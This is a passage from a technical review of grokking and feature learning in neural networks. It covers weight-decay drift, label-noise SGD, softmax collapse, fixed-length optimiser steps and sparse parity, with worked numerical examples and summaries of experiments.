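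In this account the training loss falls while the features improve. Strengthening a pattern from 0.02 to 0.99 would cut the share of it still missing from 50% to 2%, and its squared error by a factor of more than 600. The fall in loss could be hard to see on a plot if the pattern made up a small part of the target. The theory therefore explains how features can change after training accuracy levels off, which is a weaker condition than a flat training loss.

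It also predicts the length of the delay. The factor 2λ multiplies the whole equation, and each update advances time in proportion to the learning rate η, which scales every step. When λ is small, the number of updates needed should therefore be proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving either η or λ should double the delay.

To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. They did the same with 1,890 one-block transformers on a 42 × 45 grid. In both grids, networks with weak decay memorised the training pairs but had not generalised by the end of training. Moderate decay produced grokking, and strong decay prevented the networks from fitting the data or made them lose the fit. Among the runs that grokked, the time of the transition scaled inversely with ηλ, as predicted. For the transformers,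 the median value of ηλ times the number of updates to 80% test accuracy was 0.92, so a transformer with ηλ = 0.0001 would typically need about 9,200 updates.

The grids are better evidence for the timing than for the growth of features. The theoretical curve separating memorisation from grokking in the small networks has four fitted parameters, one of which multiplies the predicted time by about 25. The fitted values of two others, the starting strength of the pattern and the strength needed to generalise, differ by only 0.03%. Pracher and colleagues treat these as effective quantities that do not show how much the kernel grew.

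The scaling can also occur with fixed features, as they acknowledge. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a similar law by treating the outputs near a perfect fit as linear in the weights, which amounts to holding the features fixed. In their law, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the squared weight norm at memorisation to that after grokking, and inversely proportional to a contraction rate of at least ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate.

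Measurements of the kernel give more direct evidence. In the modulo 97 run, Pracher and colleagues grouped the kernel by correct answer and removed changes in its overall size. Wave-like patterns matching the structure of the task sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

They also intervened on the kernel by training 40 pairs of networks, each pair with identical starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 updates, they gave one network in each pair an extra penalty that drew its kernel towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Early changes in the kernel can evidently affect generalisation much later. However, the penalty also passed on information from the trained network, so the experiment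 does not show that ordinary training makes the same changes for the reason the theory gives.

The derivation assumes squared loss, very small steps computed on the whole training set, and an output that scales as a power of the weights. The formula for the missing fraction holds the kernel fixed, although the next step lets it change. The growth equation treats one pattern as unaffected by the others and takes a to be constant and positive. The transformers violate the scaling assumption but still showed the predicted timing, which suggests that the timing does not depend on every detail of the theory.

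### Drifting from one perfect fit to another

A network with more weights than it needs can usually fit its training data in infinitely many ways. Musat (2025) proved in *The Geometry of Grokking* that under squared loss with very weak weight decay, a network that has fitted its data stays close to the set of perfect fits and drifts along it. Near this set, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the set, so it keeps the network close but doesn't move it along. Weight decay causes the drift, in the direction along the set that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest.

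In Musat's smallest example, the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. The loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. From a start at (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the training sum. They then drift slowly to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

This model's equations have an exact solution. After the quick phase, the sum of the weights stays at 4/(2 + λ) while their difference shrinks towards zero. The table gives the values for λ = 0.01, with test inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

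| Weights | Output for 1 + 1 | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.005, 1.995) | 1.990 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| (0.495, 1.495) | 1.990 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| (0.745, 1.245) | 1.990 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |
| (0.995, 0.995) | 1.990 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The training loss stays positive and constant while the model improves, so a falling training loss cannot be the cause. But the first weight grows only because some error remains. At the start of the drift this weight is almost zero, so weight decay barely shrinks it. Weight decay alone keeps the output at 1.99 instead of 2, and this shortfall pushes both weights up equally. The residual described by Pracher and colleagues and the drift described by Musat are thus two parts of the same balance between weight decay and the remaining error.

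As in the RFM example with one training point, success depends on whether the solutions the method is biased towards suit the task. Here, of all the rules that fit the training data perfectly, the true rule has the smallest sum of squared weights.

The example also suggests that a network can keep training with very little loss. Dividing λ by ten makes the training loss about a hundred times smaller and the drift ten times slower. More generally, Musat showed that a network starting from a perfect fit keeps its loss below any chosen level ε if λ is less than ε divided by the sum of its squared weights. If that sum is 100, a λ below 0.00001 is enough to keep the loss below 0.001. A network does need some loss to keep training, as Mallinar and colleagues say, but by this argument the loss can be arbitrarily small if training lasts long enough.

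A linear model only reweights fixed inputs, so its drift is not feature learning. In a network with more layers, the drift also changes the first layer, and therefore the features. Musat simulated this for addition modulo 37 in a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. At each step, the simulation computed the smallest second-layer weights that fit the training labels exactly. It then moved the first layer in the direction that reduces the sum of the squared weights in both layers.

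The procedure is close to an RFM's because it refits the readout exactly before every change to the features. Training loss was zero throughout. Across five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. By then the first layer had arranged the numbers in circles, much like the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in transformers.

This is the closest a neural network comes to the RFM result, because the features changed while the training loss was zero. It differs in two ways. Musat reports test accuracy for these runs, and accuracy can stay at chance while the test loss changes. The simulation also follows an approximation in which the second layer adapts instantly, and nobody trains networks this way in practice.

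Musat also compared the theory with the ordinary training of small networks on modular addition. The updates were closest to the predicted direction while the networks were grokking. The proof requires infinitesimal steps, vanishing weight decay, at least as many weights as training outputs, and a smooth network, which excludes the usual ReLU units.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) independently reached much the same description in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. In their analysis, the network first follows the path it would take without weight decay until it reaches a stationary point, then drifts slowly along the set of such points as its weights shrink.

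### Noise that survives a perfect fit

Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of training examples. The gradient varies from batch to batch, which adds noise to the updates. But at a perfect fit under squared loss, every batch gives a gradient of zero, so the noise disappears. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that SGD therefore stays at any perfect fit where it starts, however badly that fit generalises.

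Label noise keeps the weights moving. At every step, the trainer adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to each label, so the gradient is non-zero even when the network matches the true labels. Over time, the resulting random updates add up to a steady drift.

A model with two weights and output uvx shows why. Its only training example has x = 1 and label 1, so it fits perfectly whenever uv = 1, for instance at (2, 0.5) or (1, 1). With half the squared error as the loss, a step with error r changes u by −ηrv and v by −ηru. Expanding the squares gives

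new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

The sign of r has no effect on the result. Without label noise, r is zero at a perfect fit and the weights do not change. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, each step from a perfect fit shrinks the gap between u² and v² by 0.25%, and about 280 such steps would halve it. The weights therefore drift from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1), where a small change in them has the least effect on the output.

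Damian and colleagues proved more generally that SGD with label noise approaches a point where the slope of L + λR is close to zero. Here L is the training loss on the true labels, and λ is ησ² divided by the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the total curvature of the loss, which at a perfect fit equals the average squared gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. Label noise thus steers SGD towards flat minima, which are perfect fits whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches strengthen this effect.

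This result extended earlier work. According to Damian and colleagues, Blanc and others had proved that label noise moves the weights away from a perfect fit if a flatter one is nearby, but only by a distance too small to affect the predictions. HaoChen and others had shown that in a linear model whose coefficients depend on squared weights, label noise recovers the true rule when that rule uses only a few of the inputs. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) developed a more general mathematical framework for this kind of movement.

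Label noise makes the weights fluctuate around the perfect fits, so the loss on the true labels does not stay at zero. But the drift can continue without this loss falling. The theorem is less direct evidence about features. It shows that the network moves to flatter minima, and whether these have better features depends on the task and the network.

Ordinary batch noise may also have helped change the features in the networks of Mallinar and colleagues, who trained on batches of 32 pairs with strong weight decay. The error left by weight decay would have kept the batch noise from disappearing. We cannot tell from those runs how much of the change came from batch noise and how much from weight decay.

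### Cross-entropy can fall without better features

Cross-entropy is positive at any finite margin, so in exact arithmetic gradient descent never stops completely. But once a network has fitted its data, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which changes neither its predictions nor the input directions they depend on. With 31 classes, doubling the scores raises a margin of 10 to 20 and cuts the loss from 0.0014 to about 0.00000006. A large fall in cross-entropy after fitting is therefore weak evidence that the features have improved.

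In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that this scaling dominates training once networks reach 100% training accuracy on modular addition. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that only scales up the scores rose to 0.9. They designed an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the current weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no initial phase of overfitting. On this account, networks usually spend much of the delay before generalisation enlarging the scores.

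The theory of drift along perfect fits does not carry over directly to classification. Boursier and colleagues note that the set of stationary points there lies "at infinity", because the loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Musat's results do not cover cross-entropy either.

### When rounding sets the loss to zero

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the computed cross-entropy can be exactly zero at large margins. The probability of the correct class is normally computed as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the lead of the correct class over all the other classes combined. With 31 classes, if the 30 incorrect ones have equal scores, m is 3.4 less than the margin over each of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format in these experiments, adding a number much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once e^(−m) is that small, the computed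 probability is exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct class are exactly zero.

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated that it begins at m = 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit and 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. In this kind of collapse, a small number disappears when added to a large one. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes it from underflow, in which the small number itself rounds to zero.

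Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay to see how the collapse affects learning. With enough training pairs, the networks began to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. With 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. Manually setting the gradients for the correct class to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

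They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, which avoids the collapse. The networks then grokked on the same 40% of pairs without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. Shrinking the weights is therefore one way to reach features that generalise, but it is not necessary.

A computed loss of zero therefore differs from the zero loss of an RFM, which goes on improving its features. A network in softmax collapse has lost the part of its gradient that raises the score of the correct answer. The gradients for the wrong classes are still positive, and with AdamW they can do damage. Barron and colleagues describe how the running average of gradient sizes decays while every example is above the threshold. When a few examples slip back below it, AdamW divides their restored gradients by a tiny number and takes a huge step,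 which makes the loss spike.

Barron and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting the formula so that it never adds the small number to 1 before computing the gradient. They compared the two versions on a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay. Both reached 61% test accuracy. When the margins hit the 32-bit threshold, the standard version fell to 23%, while the corrected one went on to reach 85%. At such margins the loss on an example is below one ten-millionth, yet the corrected network's test accuracy was still rising.

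With weight decay, the margin eventually stops growing. AdamW adds a small constant ε to the number it divides each gradient by, so the steps shrink once the gradients are much smaller than ε. Barron and colleagues derived that the margin should settle near log(1/ε), where the shrinking steps balance weight decay. They tested this on addition modulo 31 with the corrected loss in 32-bit arithmetic.

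| ε | Predicted margin | Final margin | Approximate loss per example | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 10⁻¹² | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.0% |

The final training loss varied by a factor of more than 100 million, while test accuracy varied by one percentage point. An optimiser setting determined how low the loss went, and the loss was a very poor guide to how well the network had learned the task. Dividing the gradients by their recent size keeps the steps roughly the same length however small the loss is, until the gradients become comparable to ε. Update rules that fix the step length don't have this limit.

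## Networks that keep learning at a flat, positive training loss

### Steps that do not shrink with the gradient

A fixed-length update uses only the direction of the gradient, so the weights move the same distance at every step until the gradient is exactly zero, whether or not the loss is falling.

The gradient for one layer is a matrix that splits into separate patterns of change, each with a strength called a singular value. A normalised-gradient step divides the matrix by its length, which preserves the relative strengths. A polar step, also called an orthogonalised step, gives every pattern the same strength. If a gradient has two patterns, with strengths 3 and 0.01, a normalised step of length 0.1 moves the weights by about 0.1 along the strong pattern and 0.0003 along the weak one. A polar step of the same length moves them by about 0.07 along each. Neither step would change if the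 gradient were a million times smaller.

Muon, a recent optimiser for the hidden layers of neural networks, takes approximately polar steps based on a running average of past gradients. On modular arithmetic, networks trained with Muon grok faster than those trained with AdamW, and *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) attributes the speed-up to the equal strengths rather than to how Muon scales its steps. Both Kumar, in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan mostly used an exact polar step without the running average, to study the step by itself.

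A fixed step length guarantees neither a plateau nor useful learning. Take a model with a single weight w, a loss of w² and steps of length 0.3. From w = 3.15, the loss falls for ten steps, so there is no plateau at first. The weight then alternates between 0.15 and −0.15 forever, so the loss stays at 0.0225 and the model learns nothing more.

### A loss that alternates between two values

Learning can continue during such an oscillation if the model has other weights with little effect on the loss. For example, suppose the correct weights are (0, 1) and the loss is the squared error in the first weight plus 0.001 times the squared error in the second. Training starts at (0.15, 0) with normalised steps of length 0.3. Each step is almost entirely along the first weight, so that weight keeps jumping between 0.15 and −0.15, while the error in the second weight shrinks by about 0.2% per step.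 The last column of the table is the squared cosine of the angle between the current and the correct weights.

| Steps | Weights | Loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (±0.15, 0) | 0.0235 | 0 |
| 350 | (±0.15, 0.50) | 0.0227 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | (±0.15, 0.86) | 0.0225 | 0.97 |
| Limit | (±0.15, 1) | 0.0225 | 0.98 |

The loss falls by only 4% while the alignment goes from zero to almost one. Kumar proved that linear regression with normalised steps behaves like this more generally if it starts close enough to a balanced oscillation. The height of the plateau is proportional to the square of the step size. Ordinary gradient descent with a stable step reaches zero loss on the same problems, so the plateau comes from the optimiser rather than the difficulty of the task.

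If new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, the test loss in this example is just as flat. The second weight's input hardly varies, so learning that weight greatly improves the alignment but barely improves the predictions. The example illustrates how a model can make progress while its loss is flat, but it does not show feature learning because the model is linear.

Kumar looked for the same effect in small networks trained to imitate a teacher, a fixed network whose output depends on a few known input directions. The student network had one layer of ReLU units and a frozen readout, so all the learning had to happen in its features. Kumar tried 33 configurations, with different teachers and step sizes close to the largest that keeps training stable.

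The loss oscillated for thousands of steps. In the 15 configurations that Kumar analysed in most detail, each change in the loss almost exactly reversed the previous one. In three examples that Kumar plotted over 8,000 steps, the loss averaged over neighbouring steps stayed nearly constant or rose, while the leading directions of the student's AGOP turned towards the teacher's.

Kumar scored the alignment of the worst-matched direction on a scale from 0 to 1. This score was still rising in the second half of training in 29 of the 33 configurations, and had settled by then in the other four. With ReLU teachers that used 16 or more directions, the score rose but ended below 0.2, so the student never recovered the weakest direction.

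To test whether the new directions were useful, Kumar kept only the part of the hidden weights that lay along the leading AGOP directions and fitted a new readout. In the six clearest ReLU configurations, the student's training loss was about 5 to 11 times the loss after the refit. This comparison favours the features because Kumar measured the refit's loss on the same examples used to fit it. Removing the other directions also changes the features, so a poor readout may not explain the whole gap.

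### Small outputs and frozen layers

Kumar also proved that a nonlinear network can learn all of the teacher's directions during a plateau. The theorem describes an infinitely wide ReLU student whose readout is frozen at a very small scale. The student takes polar steps on the exact average loss over all inputs, so its training and test losses are the same. While the loss stays within 1% of its initial value, the leading AGOP directions come to span exactly the space of the teacher's directions. Later the loss drops by at least 3% of the variance of the labels.

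The small readout keeps the outputs too small to affect the loss much at first. Under ordinary gradient descent, it would also shrink the gradient for the hidden weights and slow them down. Polar steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so the hidden weights move at full speed. In the theorem, halving the scale of the readout doubles the time by which the loss is guaranteed to have dropped, but doesn't change the time at which the features align. Kumar proved a counterpart for ordinary gradient descent in *Awakening of the Buddha*.

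This theorem covers both losses at once, but the plateau is near the starting loss, where a plateau is less puzzling. The theorem also requires a readout below a threshold that Kumar did not calculate, and at least 400 input directions irrelevant to the task.

Kumar could switch the plateau on and off in deeper students, which had 4 to 24 layers, each adding its output to that of the layer before. When Kumar froze every layer after the first, the two-step average of the loss stayed within 5% in almost all runs. The alignment of the worst-matched direction still rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In 8-layer students, training the later layers too, with smaller steps than the first, lowered the loss by 8% to 14%. Freezing or unfreezing the later layers mid-run switched between the two behaviours, and the alignment rose in both when the later layers took smaller steps. Training the first layer was enough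 to improve the features, but whether the loss fell depended on the layers that turned those features into outputs.

The plateau in the deep students also depended on the optimiser. When only the first layer trained, gradient descent and Adam lowered the loss. Muon's usual approximation to the polar step disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving alignment, as did the running averages that Kumar tried, but a more accurate approximation preserved it. These experiments therefore do not show that networks trained with Muon as it is used in practice learn features while the loss stays flat.

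### Classifiers that have already fitted their data

The student networks in these experiments still had high training error. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether features can also improve at a flat loss once a classifier labels every training example correctly. They trained ReLU networks on modular addition with cross-entropy, using polar steps for the hidden weights, normalised-gradient steps for the readout, and weight decay for both.

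They tracked the features with the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden units' outputs that depends only on a + b. For a hidden unit with output h(a, b), let h̄ be its average over all p² pairs and h̄(s) its average over the p pairs whose sum is s. The Fourier fraction is

A = Σ (h̄(a + b) − h̄)² / Σ (h(a, b) − h̄)²,

where both sums run over all pairs and all hidden units. The name comes from the fact that any function of a + b is a sum of waves in a + b.

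A unit that responds only to a has a Fourier fraction of zero, because every sum occurs exactly once with every value of a. A unit that outputs 1 for a single memorised pair and 0 for all others has a fraction of 1/(p + 1), or about 0.03 for p = 31. A network can perform well without a high fraction. The fraction is only 0.4 in a wide network of squaring units with the largest possible margin by one standard measure, because squaring also creates terms that do not depend on a + b alone.

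The main experiment has 20 runs at p = 31, each with 512 hidden units, a new random start and a new random split into 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fixed the settings and the window to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before drawing these runs. They had chosen both from a search over 48 earlier runs, after a search of 96 runs at p = 17 found nothing suitable. The selection rule used held-out accuracy, so the 20 runs test one chosen configuration on new data and do not show how a typical configuration behaves.

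In all 20 runs, the network classified every training pair correctly at every update in the window. The training loss stayed near 1.5, compared with 3.43 for a uniform guess, and varied by 6.3% to 7.8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to nearly 0.12. A refit on the training pairs first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the network reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

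The Fourier fraction rose mostly because other activity shrank. Over the window, the variation that depended only on a + b grew by 22% to 31%, while the total variation fell to about a fifth of its initial value. The shrinking may also have affected the refit, because its penalty on large coefficients affects small features more. The researchers note that the refit's early success does not show whether the directions improved or the scale changed.

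### Why the loss stays level

The step length and weight decay together set the size of the readout. With learning rate η and decay λ, each update shrinks the readout by ηλ times its size and adds a step of length η. The shrinkage and the step can balance when the readout has size 1/λ, which is 5 in these runs. The readout stayed almost exactly at this size throughout the window. The hidden weights started very large and were still shrinking, losing more than half their size.

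The class scores also shrank. Their typical size on the training pairs, measured from the average score, fell from about 0.73 to about 0.47. If nothing else had changed, the network would have become less confident and its loss would have risen. Since the loss stayed roughly level, the smaller scores must have favoured the correct answers more cleanly. So the improving features probably lowered the loss by about as much as the shrinking scores raised it.

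Within its 8% range, the loss rose to a peak inside the window and then declined. During the rise, the refit passed 70% accuracy, while the network's own held-out accuracy was at most 5.7%. Most of the network's improvement came after the peak, and its loss fell by 1.5% to 3.4% as held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether this small fall was necessary. For p = 23, they preregistered a criterion that allowed almost no decrease in the loss before held-out accuracy reached 90%. At least 18 of 20 runs had to pass, but only ten did. They then preregistered a weaker criterion that applied only until accuracy reached 50%, and all 20 new runs passed. In those runs, the loss never fell more than 0.05% below its previous highest value before accuracy reached 50%, and it ended 3.8% to 5.9% above where it had started. A falling training loss therefore cannot explain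 the first half of the recovery, but the evidence for the second half is weaker.

These results don't show that the test loss was flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan plot it for the main runs but give no values or tolerance. It probably fell between the start and end of the window, since the network went from getting every held-out pair wrong to getting nearly all of them right. It is most likely to have been flat early on, when the refit improved while the network's held-out accuracy was still close to zero, but accuracy alone cannot confirm this. The runs are good evidence that features can improve without a falling training loss, but they don't establish the stronger claim that Mallinar and colleagues made about both losses.

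### Two theorems with constructed starting points

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved two theorems about networks with one hidden layer, trained with the same kinds of update but without weight decay on the readout. In both theorems, training starts at or very near weights that the researchers constructed using the training data, and the results cover only a limited stretch of training. Neither theorem shows that training from a random start would reach such weights.

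In one theorem, the training set is just under half the addition table, made up of the pairs (a, b) for which b − a is a non-zero square modulo p. The theorem holds for every prime p from 101 upwards. Training accuracy stays at 100%, and the training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a uniform guess, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. For p = 101, the theorem requires at least 515,302 hidden units.

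The construction uses three groups of units. A core group classifies every training pair correctly by a tiny margin. A harmful group is active only on held-out pairs, where it pushes the output towards wrong answers. A helper group responds only to the first number and has no effect on the output. Weight decay shrinks every unit's weights, but the polar step in each update offsets this enough to keep the core's responses constant. The harmful and helper units receive no gradient from the training pairs, so their weights keep shrinking. Once the harmful units are weak enough, the core determines the answers on held-out pairs too.

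The network therefore learns no new features in this construction. It had the useful ones from the start and stops responding to the harmful ones. The Fourier fraction rises mainly because helper units that never influenced a prediction fade away. This changes what the network responds to, but it is a much weaker change than learning the structure of addition.

The theorem does not cover the test loss, but the bounds in its proof imply that this loss is flat as well. The core and the harmful units can separate the scores of any two classes by only a few thousandths, on both training and held-out pairs. The fitted network's predictions therefore stay nearly uniform across the classes, and the loss on every held-out pair stays within about a hundredth of log p even while accuracy rises from zero to 100%.

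The other theorem shows that the training loss need not be so high. Each pair enters the training set with a probability of 80%. For large enough primes p, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training set, training accuracy stays at 100% and the training loss stays within 5% of any chosen positive level, however low. The refit is accurate from the first update, while the network becomes accurate only at the end of the stretch. The Fourier fraction increases at every update but remains of order 1/p.

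This construction is even further from practice. It uses p²(p − 1)² hidden units, or 864,900 for p = 31, and the researchers did not calculate how large p must be. The starting features can already express every function on the addition table. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, the refit improves because it picks a better combination of these features.

They also trained networks from random starts on the first theorem's training set, with a similar schedule, p = 101 and only 512 hidden units. In ten runs with very small readout steps, the refit's held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90% while the training loss varied by at most 0.05%. The network's own held-out accuracy stayed at zero during that period. The features therefore became useful to a new readout during the plateau, which did not happen in the RFM. But these networks had not fitted their data. When the refit began to improve,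 their training accuracy was roughly 80% and their loss was within about 1.5% of log p, so they belong with the plateaus near the starting loss.

### How far the effect depends on the recipe

For networks with two to five hidden layers, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the plateau in each run from the training loss alone, as the stretch around the loss's late peak where the two-step average stayed within about 3% of that peak. A run passed if at least three quarters of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90% happened during the plateau, the Fourier fraction of the last hidden layer gained at least 0.02, and the network got every training pair right at every check. Final held-out accuracy also had to be at least 99%. A depth counted as a success if at least 37 of its 40 runs passed.

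| Setting | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, p = 31 | 34 of 40 |
| 3 hidden layers, p = 31 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 hidden layers, p = 31 | 39 of 40 |
| 5 hidden layers, p = 31 | 38 of 40 |
| 3 layers, normalised-gradient steps | 0 of 20 |
| 4 layers, p = 23 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 layers, 512 units per layer instead of 256 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 or 4 layers, p = 47 or 61, retuned | 9 of 160 |

The high pass rates for three to five layers required careful tuning. The researchers used 199 development runs to choose the settings. For each evaluated run at these depths, they also trained a preliminary network from the same initialisation and on the same data split. They then set the last layer's step size according to when the preliminary network reached 10% held-out accuracy. A single fixed step size worked almost as well with three and five layers, but with four layers it reduced the number of passing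 runs from 20 out of 20 to five.

One clean example is enough to show that a fitted network can improve its features at a level training loss, so this kind of tuning does not undermine that claim. But tuned runs cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training. When the researchers used one fixed recipe for networks with a single hidden layer and varied only the prime, the training loss stayed within 10% over the chosen window in most runs at p = 17, but in hardly any at 11, 13, 19, 23 or 29.

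The most informative failures are the normalised-gradient runs, which generalised while their training loss kept falling. They started from the same weights and splits as 20 of the successful three-layer runs, and their hidden weights also took steps of fixed length. Fixed-length steps are therefore not enough to produce the plateau, and generalisation in this task does not depend on having one. The comparison somewhat favours polar steps, because the normalised-gradient runs reused settings tuned for them. Settings tuned for normalised steps might also have given a flat loss.

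At p = 47 and 61, 155 of the 160 retuned runs passed a looser test that allowed the loss to rise and some training pairs to be wrong. With 80% of the table as training data, the typical loss changed by between −2.9% and +9.5% while first the refit and then the network improved. With half the table, the typical loss grew by between 136% and 1,312% from a very low level. A loss that rises this much is not flat, but since it rose, a falling training loss cannot have caused the improvement.

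### A transformer with a shrinking output

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained one-block transformers on 20% of the table for p = 113. In all ten runs with the standard layout and polar steps, the networks generalised, but the training loss fell by 7% to 10% while held-out accuracy rose.

To prevent this, the researchers multiplied all the class scores by a single number, the output gain, which started at 2 and decayed towards 1 over thousands of updates. All ten runs met a criterion similar to the one for deeper networks, except that it allowed the loss to rise. The networks classified every training pair correctly at every check in the scored window, and final held-out accuracy was at least 99.9%. As held-out accuracy rose, the training loss increased by 18% to 55%. With the gain fixed at 1.5, 2 or 3, the loss fell in all nine runs, though the networks still generalised.

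Rescaling all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged, so the gain changed the direction of the loss curve but was not necessary for generalisation. We may therefore learn little about a fitted network from its training loss. The researchers had to build the flat or rising curve into this transformer, whose loss and features would otherwise have improved together.

The refit led the network in the one-hidden-layer runs but trailed it in every transformer run, reaching 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates later. The transformers had useful information at only a few frequencies, but the refit weighted all 56 equally, including those that only encoded memorised training pairs. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan kept only the eight strongest frequencies, the refit led in all ten runs. But the network's own scores led by about as much when filtered in the same way. The delay in the transformer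 was therefore at least partly due to memorised terms masking a good answer that its own readout could already give.

The recipe was less reliable at some other sizes. It passed in all ten runs at p = 89, but in seven of ten at p = 149 and five of ten at p = 61. Two-block transformers failed in all 25 runs. In the ten of those runs that trained on 20% of the table, the loss rose and held-out accuracy reached 99% as before, but 1,400 to 5,700 updates later the networks began to get training pairs wrong again and held-out accuracy fell. In three exploratory runs, reducing the step size of the hidden weights after the networks had generalised kept every training pair correct.

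Muon can undo learning in a similar way. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), one transformer that had grokked fell to as low as 29.49% accuracy and ended 100,000 steps of training at 96.48%. Freezing both the input embeddings and the final layer partway through training prevented such drops, but freezing only the final layer did not.

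## Proofs that features can form before loss falls

Classifiers that had already fitted their training data needed fixed-length steps and careful tuning to improve their features while training loss stayed level. Ordinary gradient descent is enough before a network has fitted anything, because plenty of error remains. The loss can stay near its starting value for most of training while the features form. Most of the proofs assume fresh examples at every step or the exact average loss, so a single flat curve describes both training and test loss.

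### A weak signal in sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner is not given the positions of these k bits. If bits 1 and 4 are relevant, the input (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) has the label −1.

The task is hard because a model that multiplies the wrong set of bits does no better than guessing: it is right exactly half the time, even if only one bit in the set is wrong. Any method that learns from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs on the order of n^k such averages.

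In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Every kind solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials at some learning rate. In almost all of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped sharply.

The gradient contains information about the relevant bits that the accuracy does not. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all equal one, with a loss of minus the label y times the output, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of yxᵢ over the inputs whose bits have a positive sum. Multiplying the label by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. The sign of the sum is more strongly correlated with short products than with long ones. For n = 5 and k = 2, the average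 is 3/8 for the two relevant bits and −1/8 for the other three. The first step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though a single unit of this kind cannot compute the parity.

Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap. For the unit above it is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so it shrinks quickly as k grows. With 51 bits, the average for a relevant bit has size 0.112 when k = 2 but only 0.0023 when k = 4. The random error in an average over N examples is about 1/√N, so detecting the signal takes very roughly 80 examples when k = 2 and 190,000 when k = 4. In general, it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

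*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can learn the whole task, the parity of k out of n input bits, with about n^(k-1) examples. The training method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores small entries. Each example supplies n numbers, one per input bit, so the total amount of data is close to the theoretical minimum of n^k numbers.

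### Why the network is not guessing

The timing of success is better evidence against random search than the shape of the loss curve or the scaling with k. A random search would also produce a long plateau and a sudden drop, and if it tried only sets of k bits, it would need about n^k guesses. But it would be as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost at once. Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on the examples that followed. Extra width, which would amount to more random searches in parallel, stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain point.

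They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. Fixed features cannot explain the success either, because no fixed feature set as small as the ones in their narrow networks can fit every sparse parity with readout weights of reasonable size.

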